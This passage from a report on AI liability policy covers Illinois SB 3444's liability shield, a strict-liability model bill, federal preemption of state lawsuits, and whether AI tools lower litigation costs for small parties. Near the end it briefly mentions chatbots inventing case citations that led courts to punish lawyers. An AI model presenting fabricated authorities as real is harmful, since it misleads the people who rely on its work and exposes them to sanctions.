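Some lawmakers want changes that would widen the gap. In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in Illinois. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly (PPC Land, 2026). These harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The developer would also have to publish safety reports. Victims of the worst accidents would have a much smaller chance of winning in court, because proving ordinary carelessness would no longer be enough.

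OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444 in April. Anthropic opposed it, and its head of US state policy, Cesar Fernandez, told Fortune (2026) that a transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in May that the company did not support the bill's liability shield. Illinois then enacted SB 315, which requires annual audits. SB 3444 is not publicly known to have passed.

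One serious argument for limiting liability is that fear of negligence suits can discourage developers from recording the dangers they find, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note. A limit that applied only to developers who test thoroughly and publish honestly could reward that work. Critics of SB 3444 objected that it required very little of developers in return for limiting their liability.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) uses nearly the same thresholds for the opposite purpose. Its model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness and would avoid much of the cost of discovery. The bill would not help anyone with a smaller injury, and a developer might be unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

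### A federal law that overrides the states

Congress could remove many remedies at once by overriding state law. The lawsuits against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack rely on California law, as do CCDH's anti-SLAPP defense and most negligence and contract claims. A federal act that replaced only state safety rules would leave these claims and defenses in place, but one that barred any state-law claim over how a developer builds or tests a model could end the safety suits before a judge considered the evidence.

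In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would turn several state laws into national ones, an approach it called "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). That same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. How either proposal would treat private suits under state law is unconfirmed.

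OpenAI argues that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. Uniform rules could also help startups, which can't afford lawyers to track 50 sets of requirements. But a small company gains little from simpler rules for frontier developers if state laws already exempt it. Congress had still not passed a framework by September, and OpenAI said it would support state laws until one passed (The Star, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). The company had also called for strengthening California's SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before (Fortune, 2026).

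### Do AI tools make lawsuits cheaper for small parties?

AI can draft complaints, search documents and find precedents, which should help people who cannot afford many hours of a lawyer's time. No known published study compares how much AI has reduced legal bills for small and large parties. The closest evidence is a 2023 experiment in which the law professors Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz gave legal tasks to 60 students. GPT-4 saved fast and slow students roughly the same amount of time. Where it improved the quality of the work, the weakest students gained most. The experiment did not measure what clients paid or who won, and current models are far more capable.

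Lawyers' hourly rates have been rising, so faster work does not guarantee a smaller bill. A lawyer working for a share of the award has more reason to cut costs than one who bills by the hour. In the hypothetical $150,000 case, such a lawyer can expect $30,000, so the cost of the work would have to fall by more than 92%, from $400,000 to below $30,000, to make the case worth taking.

A developer can use the same AI tools as its challengers, often with better models and more computing power. If AI lets it write motions at a tenth of the price, it can file more of them, and the other side has to answer each one. Small parties also have fewer people to check what the AI writes, and courts have punished lawyers and people representing themselves for citing cases that a chatbot invented. An author who used ChatGPT to prepare a suit against OpenAI would also be giving OpenAI her notes.
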